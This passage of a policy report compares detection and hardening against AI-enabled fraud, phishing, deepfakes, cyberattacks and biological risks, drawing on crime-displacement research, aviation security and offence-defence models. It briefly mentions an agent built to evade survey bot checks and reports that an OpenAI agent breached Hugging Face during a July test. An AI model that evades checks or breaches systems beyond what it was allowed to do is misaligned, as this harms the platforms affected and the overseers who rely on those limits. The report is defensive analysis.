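The replacements could have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) therefore judges readiness by how easily an organisation can change algorithms. Systems that encrypt messages can also combine an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both.

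Adding a new signature algorithm protects nobody until the systems that check signatures stop accepting the old one, just as a passkey adds little while the password still works. Software can usually make that change through an update, but some devices have the old algorithm built into their hardware. The NSA warns that buying more of these devices now could mean costly replacements later.

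## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Detection and hardening each produced good results in some of the eight cases and weak results in others. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Protected | Detection | Hardening | Best measured result | Where attacks moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and passkeys | Logins | Email filters, staff training | Passkeys, security keys | Security keys stopped every phishing attempt at Google, in about a dozen challenges | Fallback codes, passkey registration, stolen sessions |
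| Cards and bank transfers | Money in accounts | Fraud monitoring | Chips, name checks | British counterfeit card losses fell 87% from 2016 to 2025 | Scams that persuade the payer |
| Cloned voices and faces | Company payments, phone banking | Listeners, deepfake detectors | Callbacks, two-person approval | Case reports only | Faked confirmations, alleged in one prosecution |
| Spam and caller ID | Inboxes, phone lines | Spam filters | Authenticated email, signed calls | Gmail stops over 99.9% of spam, phishing and malicious software, by Google's count | QR codes that hide links from filters |
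| Fake images and video | Public belief | Deepfake detectors, watermarks | Signed camera files | The best detector had 79% balanced accuracy on images from the internet | Not measured |
| CAPTCHAs, surveys and essays | Accounts, polls, grades | Puzzles, typing checks, AI-text detectors | Random sampling, supervised exams | Five survey checks caught every ordinary commercial AI agent and flagged 2.4% of people | Not measured |
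| Synthetic DNA | Public health | Order screening, surveillance | Locked synthesis machines, clean air | Ultraviolet lamps cut tuberculosis in guinea pigs from 35% to 9.5% | Not measured |
| Memory-safe code | Software | Fuzzing, AI search | Memory-safe languages | Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024 | Possibly other flaws, which rose from about 70 to about 114 |

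These results are hard to rank because they measure different things. Only the card figure counts money that victims lost. Gmail's figure counts messages and Android's counts flaws, which may not have led to an attack. Most of the hardening results also concern only one kind of attack.

Five conditions might explain why one strategy works better in a given case. None of them fits all eight cases, but the existence of a suitable gate comes closest to determining whether hardening is possible.

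### A single gate

Hardening requires a point that every attack must pass through and a condition there that attackers cannot meet. Logins that accept only passkeys fit this well, whereas public debate has no such point.

Banks handle every transfer, yet authorised fraud in Britain has grown, because checking the payer's identity does not reveal a dishonest recipient. A required check helps only if it separates harmful requests from legitimate ones, as when a marketplace releases the buyer's money to the seller only after the goods arrive.

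A finished program has no single point that every attack must pass through, because an attacker may get in through any of millions of lines of code. But all of that code had to go through a compiler first, and a memory-safe language lets defenders check for memory errors there. Defenders can sometimes create a single checkpoint by moving the check to an earlier step.

### Free practice for the attacker

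A detector loses value if attackers can test their work against it in private and revise until it passes. The survey checks caught all six agents from experts who did not know the survey's contents, but an expert who knew every check built an agent that passed the four it attempted. Anyone can download an open-source image detector and study it in the same way.

Spam filters are an awkward case, because anyone can open a free email account and see which messages reach the inbox, and Microsoft's data suggest that attackers do run such tests. The filters have kept their advantage because each test passes through the provider, which learns from it, and each test damages the sending domain's reputation. How much a test harms the attacker and helps the defender therefore seems to matter more than whether attackers can run one.

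Secrecy also has a price. Outsiders cannot practise against the detector that the survey platform Prolific uses, but they cannot check its accuracy either.

### The cost of a mistake

Let P be the share of alarms that are right, M the harm that acting on a correct alarm prevents, and C the harm that acting on a false one causes. Acting on the alarms is worthwhile if

P × M > (1 − P) × C, which means P > C / (C + M).

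If putting a genuine email in the spam folder is ten times as bad as letting a spam message into the inbox, more than 91% of the filter's alarms must be correct. Gmail's published rates easily meet that standard. A false accusation of cheating is much worse. If it is 100 times as bad as missing a cheat, more than 99% of alarms must be correct. When AI writes a fifth of the essays, a detector that catches 80% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones falls short of that standard, because only about 95% of its alarms are correct.

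DNA orders are a difficult case for the idea that hardening is always the better defence when errors do serious harm. A single missed order could be catastrophic, yet the main defence is screening, and nearly all of its alarms are false. If one flagged order in 500 is hostile and each takes an hour to check, screening is worthwhile as long as stopping that order is worth more than the 499 hours spent on false alarms. Detection suits cases where false alarms take little work to check. When a missed attack would do great harm, even a poor detector is worth running, but relying on it alone is dangerous.

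### Who learns faster

Email providers see billions of messages and receive corrections from their users, so they soon have examples of a new trick to train on. Developers of image detectors are in a worse position, because their tools often fail on images from new generators.

Finding software flaws quickly is not enough, because AI has found serious flaws in open-source projects much faster than their maintainers have fixed them.

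### Who pays and who loses

Firms have more reason to harden a system if they bear the losses, as the liability shift for chip cards and Britain's refund rule both suggest.

Android is an exception, because Google paid for the move to Rust even though much of the loss from an exploited phone falls on its owner. Rust also made development faster, so Google gained even without counting security. The incentive matters most when hardening brings the payer no other benefit, as when a landlord pays for cleaner air in a rented office.

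### Does crime simply move elsewhere?

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in streets, shops and homes. Their work on *situational crime prevention*, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, includes physical hardening such as better locks. If better locks only sent burglars next door, a town would have just as many burglaries as before.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) looked for displacement in more than 200 evaluations, 102 of which allowed some inspection of it, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police. Two reviewers independently coded 574 observations from these 102 studies and saw signs of displacement in 26% of them. In 27%, they saw signs that crime also fell beyond the target of the measure. The Center advises treating the figures as a general guide, since the reviewers recorded only whether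 the evidence was consistent with each effect.

Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* attributes the improvement elsewhere partly to offenders' uncertainty. Burglars who hear that a street has new alarms may not know where the alarms stop, so they also avoid the next street.

For 13 studies with enough data, Guerette and Bowers also measured how much crime had moved. The measure compares crime counts in the treated area (A), the surrounding area (B) and a similar area elsewhere (C), before (0) and after (1):

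quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

If the treated area improved, a negative quotient indicates displacement and a positive one indicates a wider benefit. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the treated area, rise from 100 to 110 around it and stay at 200 elsewhere. The quotient is 0.05 / −0.2 = −0.25, so displacement offset a quarter of the reduction. Where displacement occurred in the 13 studies, it was only partial, and a wider benefit was slightly more likely than displacement.

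Johnson and colleagues (2012) updated the review of situational measures and got very similar results. Bowers and colleagues (2011) and Braga and colleagues (2012) found that policing focused on small areas was also at least as likely to benefit surrounding areas as to push crime into them. Some of the same studies appear in more than one review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

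This is partly because moving takes effort. Offenders tend to work in places they know, and a new area brings unfamiliar risks. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target after being thwarted.

This reason for optimism is weaker online. A fraudster who finds one bank's customers too difficult can call another's without travelling, and AI can help with an unfamiliar language or method. The research also provides the least evidence about the kinds of movement that matter most in the eight cases. Most studies looked for crime in neighbouring streets over a short period, so they would miss a move from copying cards to persuading customers. Only 14% of the observations that Guerette and Bowers reviewed concerned a switch to other targets.

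Britain's refund rule allows a rough estimate of how much online fraud moves elsewhere. Frontier Economics' figures imply that the rule prevented about £91 million of losses a year, while losses on international transfers, which it does not cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused that whole increase, it shifted losses equal to 43% of the gain. If it also caused half of the £94 million rise in scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, the share is about 95%. That rise began before the rule, so the second figure is probably too high, but neither would be unusual if online criminals can switch easily.

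Displacement can still be an improvement if the new crime does less harm than the old one. The shift from copying cards to deceiving customers was not clearly an improvement for victims, because before the refund rule British banks were much less likely to repay deceived customers than people whose cards had been copied.

### Cockpit doors and passenger screening

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States paid for both strategies in aviation. By April 2003, airlines had to fit more than 6,000 aircraft with cockpit doors that resist force and gunfire, and to keep those doors locked. The door stops an intruder whether or not anyone has recognised the danger. Passenger screeners look for weapons and dangerous people among a huge number of harmless travellers.

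Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the doors in 2008 with air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights. They calculated

cost per life saved = annual cost / (share of risk removed × annual deaths without the measure).

They assumed that an attack like that of 2001 would otherwise happen every ten years, causing an average of 300 deaths a year.

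| Measure | Annual cost | Assumed share of risk removed | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | 50 | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | 5 | $180 million |

US regulators typically accept costs of up to $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Stewart and Mueller assumed that checks before boarding provide half of the total risk reduction, and that doors, marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back provide equal shares of the rest. They then cut the marshals' share to a tenth of that because marshals are on few flights.

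The conclusion about doors holds even if those shares contain large errors. Doors would cost less than $10 million per life saved as long as they removed more than 1.33% of the risk, while marshals would need to remove 30%. Even if such an attack came only once a century, doors would cost $8 million per life saved. Stewart and Mueller (2012) repeated the conclusion that doors are very cost-effective, but this is not independent confirmation because the same researchers wrote both papers.

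*Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) estimated that airport checkpoints returned 15 cents per dollar spent. It assumed a 15% chance of an undeterred attack each year and a loss of $25 billion if the attack succeeded. Checkpoints removed 3.5% of that risk, a benefit of about $131 million for $900 million of spending. Officers who watched passengers for suspicious behaviour returned five cents per dollar. The US Government Accountability Office had reviewed more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Listeners and viewers were similarly poor at detecting many AI fakes.

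These figures cannot be compared with those for the doors, because they cover only bombs carried by passengers, which a locked cockpit does not stop. Other experts think checkpoints would catch 50% to 85% of attackers, compared with the 30% in the model. But by the same calculation, even a perfect checkpoint would return only about 41 cents per dollar spent, because the model's other layers already stop about 90% of attempts.

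Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, object to assigning fixed probabilities to attacks, as one might for earthquakes, because attackers do their own research and change their plans. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A standard analysis puts all the protection against B, which saves an expected 540,000 lives. But if the attacker can learn in advance whether B would fail, and would then switch to A, dividing the protection between the two plans saves an expected 576,000. Stewart and Mueller (2018) tested some adaptation by attackers. When the attackers had an accomplice on the airport's staff, the chance of stopping them fell modestly, from 93% to 88%, but the test covered only scenarios that the researchers thought of.

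Evidence from actual attacks is older. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service, summarises a 2006 review of five studies of the increase in airport security in the early 1970s, which included metal detectors. Hijackings fell, but Public Safety Canada notes in its summary that attackers may have turned to other kinds of terrorism, such as assassinations. The reviewers found no evaluations of measures introduced since 2001. Metal detectors did better than officers watching behaviour, perhaps because they detect objects and don't depend on judging anyone's intentions.

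Hardened doors can also do harm. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. By Stewart and Mueller's estimate, the American doors save that many lives in three years. According to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016), the BEA, the French air accident investigator, examined the locking system but recommended no change to the rules, because no system could prevent threats from both inside and outside the cockpit.

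A locked cockpit door also gives no protection while a pilot is going in or out. In 2023 the FAA issued a rule requiring a second barrier on newly built airliners, at about $35,000 each. Opening the door for a pilot and recovering an account are both legitimate ways past a defence, so both need their own protection.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

Scholars of war use the term *offence-defence balance* for how easy attacking is compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings, including the damage an attack does and the incentive to start one. It argues that knowing which side is ahead is less useful than finding ways to help the defence.

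Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, concluded that when both sides invest more, the increase often helps attackers at first and defenders later. Attackers initially benefit because they can find gaps that the defender has not covered, but with enough investment the defender covers nearly all of them.

Their model of software flaws makes this precise. A program has N flaws, the attacker has enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. Each side finds a random set, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws left for the attacker to use is

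S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses, S, is the number the attacker finds multiplied by the chance that the defender missed each one. If both sides find x of the N flaws, S = x(1 − x/N), which peaks at N/4 when each side finds half the flaws and falls to zero when each finds them all.

The results for AI-assisted searches suggest that the model should account for flaws that are found but not fixed. If the defender fixes only a share φ of the flaws it finds, S becomes x(1 − φx/N). For a program with 100 flaws, the table compares fixing every flaw found with fixing 14%, the share of reported serious flaws that open-source projects had fixed by 22 May 2026.

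| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender fixes 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 75 | 19 | 67 |
| 100 | 0 | 86 |

When the defender fixes less than half of what it finds, giving both sides better search tools helps the attacker at every level. The 14% was an early count, so the long-run share should be higher. Mozilla, which fixed everything it found in Firefox 150, is close to the middle column.

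Memory-safe languages help the defender by reducing N, the number of flaws. With 20 flaws instead of 100, the attacker has at most five usable flaws at any time instead of 25, and the defender can find all 20 with a fifth of the effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the contest, which is closer to true when new code is written in such a language. They also note that the defender gains if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, because fixing those flaws takes away more of what the attacker has found.

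The pattern does not hold everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce it:

- Full protection of any one point makes attacks there fail.
- The defender can afford to protect every point fully.
- At lower spending, gaps remain that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds at some point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because so many interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing to future work, but the earlier evidence suggests that staff training fails the first condition, since trained employees still clicked on tempting emails. An account that accepts only passkeys comes much closer to meeting that condition for fake login pages. Protecting every account remains difficult, because most organisations still use passwords.

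*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a less hopeful result. It compares how much an extra unit of AI investment helps each side, and finds that a defender's early advantage can shrink as the defender invests more. In its model, the attacker's AI also erodes the defender's AI, so a larger defence gives the attacker more to erode. The results may differ because of the type of defence, since attackers can learn to evade a detector but cannot find a flaw that has been removed, even with a better model.

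The defender's later advantage also depends on both sides taking part. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that companies invest in defence. Leading technology firms do, but an organisation that spends nothing stays at the stage where every improvement in AI helps the attacker.

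## What policy should put first

Governments can require, reward or pay for better protection where organisations do not invest in it themselves. Experts disagree about whether governments should focus on restricting AI models, detecting attacks or rebuilding the systems that attackers target.

### Controlling models or preparing society

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the AI model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because the difference is in what the user does next.

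Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on releasing models that anyone can download. Many people already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so the restrictions would have to become harsher over time to stay as effective. The restrictions also depend on a single barrier, so if a thief leaks a restricted model, everyone loses that protection. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, which is society's capacity to deal with harm. Many of their proposals are "no regret" measures, which help however dangerous AI turns out to be.

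The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but asked what would happen if it were wrong. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he describes the possibility that AI systems will learn to build better AI systems and gain dangerous abilities very quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They quote Thompson as saying that an abnormal technology compels the government to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous, and object that he does not say where such controls would end.

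Kapoor and Narayanan think a rule needs a stronger justification if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They expect restrictions to delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Nuclear controls were easier to enforce because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They do see value in milder measures, such as testing models before release, if these give defenders time to prepare. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later lifted those limits, and online banking now relies on encryption.

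Both sides can accept that a delay is useful, but its value depends largely on how defenders use it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave defenders early warning of serious flaws, but open-source projects could not fix them as quickly as the warnings arrived. A delay of a few months achieves little unless someone also pays for the repairs.

Governments may tighten control regardless of what researchers advise. In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts that US officials will add restrictions gradually, in response to alarming incidents. A 2026 executive order already has the NSA decide which models raise national security concerns, and creates a voluntary arrangement for the government to see them before release. Leicht accepts that the risks are real but fears that intelligence agencies will gain too much power. Leicht wants Congress to pass a law soon and independent organisations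 to test the models.

### What "resilience" includes

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more expensive, defence stops the use from causing its first harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write tailored phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend against others by warning staff about suspicious emails, or by requiring a second employee's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among those files to make them less useful to a criminal who steals them.

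This framework helps planners notice gaps, but it groups detection and hardening together as defence. For example, a warning about a suspicious email is detection, while requiring a second approval is close to hardening.

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, favours detection more openly and wants public investment in "defensive AI", models that learn what normal activity looks like in a power grid or a laboratory and flag or halt anything unusual. Banks and email providers already use such models with some success, but these organisations see huge numbers of attacks and soon learn which alarms were right. A small water utility may never have seen an attack, so most of its alarms would probably be false. Nouri acknowledges that tools for detecting AI-generated disinformation are not keeping up. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*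 announced another version of defensive AI, which gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides resilience into resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to a shock. The table shows that the main texts in this debate give examples of both detection and hardening.

| Source | Examples of detection | Examples of hardening |
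|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Email filters, DNA order screening | Safer browsers and operating systems |
| Bernardi and colleagues | AI content detectors, phishing warnings | A second approval for sensitive files |
| Nouri | Monitoring power grids for unusual activity | Automatic repair of software flaws |
| Bengio and colleagues | Real-time labelling of synthetic media | Converting old code into safer forms |

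A government could therefore spend its whole resilience budget on detectors, or none of it.

### Evidence and money

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against harm from AI. Many are at an early stage, and others have had no systematic evaluation. Chip cards and security keys have a longer record, but most of it predates today's AI. Callbacks and two-person approval are the easiest to test, and so far only case reports support them. A company could send staff realistic fake payment requests and compare those who follow the new procedure with those who do not. With about 200 employees in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share who release the money.

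Funding was also small in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues list grants from the UK AI Security Institute totalling up to £4 million, about as much as British customers lost to authorised payment fraud every two and a half days in 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI had a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation had pledged $25 billion, but that sum also covers research on curing diseases. For comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

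Funding grew during 2026. OpenAI said in March that its foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, though this includes health, jobs and community programmes. Zaremba later reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. Zaremba wants to prioritise defenders with little money and measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence. Much of the new money therefore comes from OpenAI and its foundation, which may favour defences that use AI over simpler ones because OpenAI sells AI.

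Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to the fact that whoever pays for a safer system receives only part of the benefit. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives governments a more self-interested reason to pay. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents and attacks. A second country starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses only 10. The second country nets 80 a year to the first's 60, so its total gain catches up eight years after the first one started.

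### Policy instruments

A mandate requires companies to meet a security standard by a set date. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to limit their products' attack surfaces, choose secure default settings and supply security updates. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and the main duties start in December 2027. Governments can also use their power as buyers. The US executive order of June 2026 sets deadlines for federal agencies to replace their cryptography, and suppliers that sell the same product to everyone will have to upgrade it for private customers too.

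Liability makes a company pay for harm but lets the company choose how to prevent it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a software maker can owe compensation for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed private data. Unlike Britain's refund rule, it does not cover money that a deceived customer sends to a criminal. Firms may respond to liability by adding detection, as many British payment firms did.

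Standards define what counts as adequate security. NIST's 2025 login guidelines define phishing resistance by its result, so any technology that achieves it can qualify. Outside federal agencies, the guidelines are binding only when a regulator, insurer or customer requires them.

Public funding suits work that benefits everyone but that no single company would pay for. The British grants of up to £200,000 each support projects to protect public systems from AI-related harm. DARPA's TRACTOR programme for translating old code is more clearly aimed at hardening.

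Some organisations cannot afford to upgrade without help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme starts with American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits. It adds that one of OpenAI's own agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

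The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so even if they received the whole $1 billion, each would get about $11,000. Part of the value is a discount on OpenAI's own products, which recipients may have to replace or pay for in full when the subsidy ends. A small utility also needs someone to install the repairs the tools suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan want public support for organisations like these, as does Nouri. The US grant programme for state and local cybersecurity also had $1 billion, for the four years to 2025.

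### Where current policy leans

The US government mainly hardens its own systems. Federal staff must use phishing-resistant logins, and agencies have deadlines for adopting new cryptography. For private organisations, it relies more on detection, such as screening DNA orders, and on early access to AI models. Its main attempt to harden a private network is phone call signing, which doesn't cover many calls on older equipment.

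The EU goes furthest in making private companies harden their systems, through strong customer authentication for payments and the Cyber Resilience Act for products. It relies more on detection for synthetic media and DNA, since the AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI output and the proposed Biotech Act uses screening.

Britain tends to impose a duty or a cost on firms and let them choose the defence. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, saw a shift towards more intervention in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws. One of them, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would extend existing security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require faster reports of incidents. DSIT (2026), the government's technology department, said that the bill would return to Parliament in the new session. Firms could meet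 much of these security duties with either monitoring or hardening. In May 2025 the government announced that its online services would offer passkeys as an alternative to text-message codes, but thieves can still target the codes while both options are available.

### Objections to putting hardening first

Adoption is slow, and few organisations had deployed passkeys at scale by 2026. This matters less when a defence protects each adopter whether or not others adopt it. An account that accepts only passkeys resists fake login pages even if no other account does, whereas a missing signature on a photograph means little until nearly all genuine photographs are signed. Promoting passkeys therefore brings benefits early, while promoting signed photographs as a test of truth may not do so for years. Car safety is an encouraging precedent. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's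 summary of the framework, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts and crumple zones, which were introduced one car at a time, contributed to the fall.

**A mandate can lock in the wrong technology.** HAWK looked like a promising signature scheme until researchers weakened it in July 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism of single barriers also applies to an algorithm that many systems share. In their 2025 essay, they recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when many computers shared the same weaknesses. Rules can reduce this risk by specifying a result, as NIST does, and by requiring products that can switch algorithms through an update. Regulators can also require companies that store passkeys to let customers move their passkeys to a competitor.

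**Some people cannot use the hardened system.** They may lack a recent phone or an identity document, which would matter most if many websites required personhood credentials. They need an alternative that is equally secure, because attackers will use a weaker one. For logins, one option is a plug-in security key. Giving two $25 keys to each of a million customers would cost $50 million. Detection also excludes people, but less visibly, as when software flags a second-language student's essay or gives a website visitor a low score without explanation.

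A hardened system protects only the people who have joined it. Detection can protect the others during the transition.

### Detection as a bridge

A company can often add a detector within months, without asking customers to change anything. Suppose fraud would cost customers £100 million a year if they had no protection. A hardened system covers 10% of customers in the first year, 30% in the second and so on, reaching 90% in the fifth, and stops all of the fraud against those it covers. A detector stops 60% of the fraud in the first year, but attackers learn to evade it, so that share falls by ten percentage points a year. The table shows the remaining losses.

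| Year | Detector only | Hardening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40m | £90m | £36m |
| 2 | £50m | £70m | £35m |
| 3 | £60m | £50m | £30m |
| 4 | £70m | £30m | £21m |
| 5 | £80m | £10m | £8m |
| Total | £300m | £250m | £130m |

The detector is better for the first two years, and hardening is better after that. Using both roughly halves the losses that remain with hardening alone. These figures assume that criminals do not move to other methods. If half the losses that hardening prevented came back through other methods, hardening alone would leave losses of £375 million over the five years, more than the detector's total. Hardening would still have the lower annual loss from the fourth year.

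A temporary defence can easily become permanent. If the detector keeps losses tolerable, the company has less reason to finish the switch. Most chip cards still carry a magnetic stripe more than 20 years after Britain's liability shift.

A deadline is one way to prevent this. A regulator that wanted banks to stop using text-message codes could set three dates. From the first, every bank would have to offer passkeys; from the second, new accounts could not use codes; and from the third, banks would bear all losses from stolen codes on accounts that still accepted them. Britain plans to phase in the duties in its cyber bill and consult on technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the date does not change if attackers improve faster than expected, and governments sometimes miss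 deadlines. For example, the replacement for the US DNA screening framework was due in August 2025 and appeared in November 2026.

A measured trigger would respond to the attackers' progress. An independent laboratory could test a detector every three months on new fakes, with the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine items by mistake. Let m be the lowest detection rate the regulator will accept, a the number of percentage points the detector loses each year, and y the number of years the switch takes. The switch must start when the detection rate falls to

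m + a × y.

If the minimum detection rate is 40%, the rate falls by ten points a year and the switch takes three years, the switch must start by the time the rate reaches 70%. The detector in the example above begins at 60%, so the switch should already be under way. BitMind's video detector, which caught 24% of fakes at this false alarm rate, would be below the minimum from the start.

The regulator has to estimate a, and a new generator can suddenly lower a detector's score. Developers may also train their detectors on old test material, so the laboratory has to keep collecting new fakes. Fraud losses are a poor substitute for the test because victims often report them late, especially after investment scams. A trigger is useful only if something can replace the detector, which is not yet true for pictures on social media. Where a replacement exists, a regulator can start the switch on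 a fixed date or when the detector fails its test, whichever comes first.
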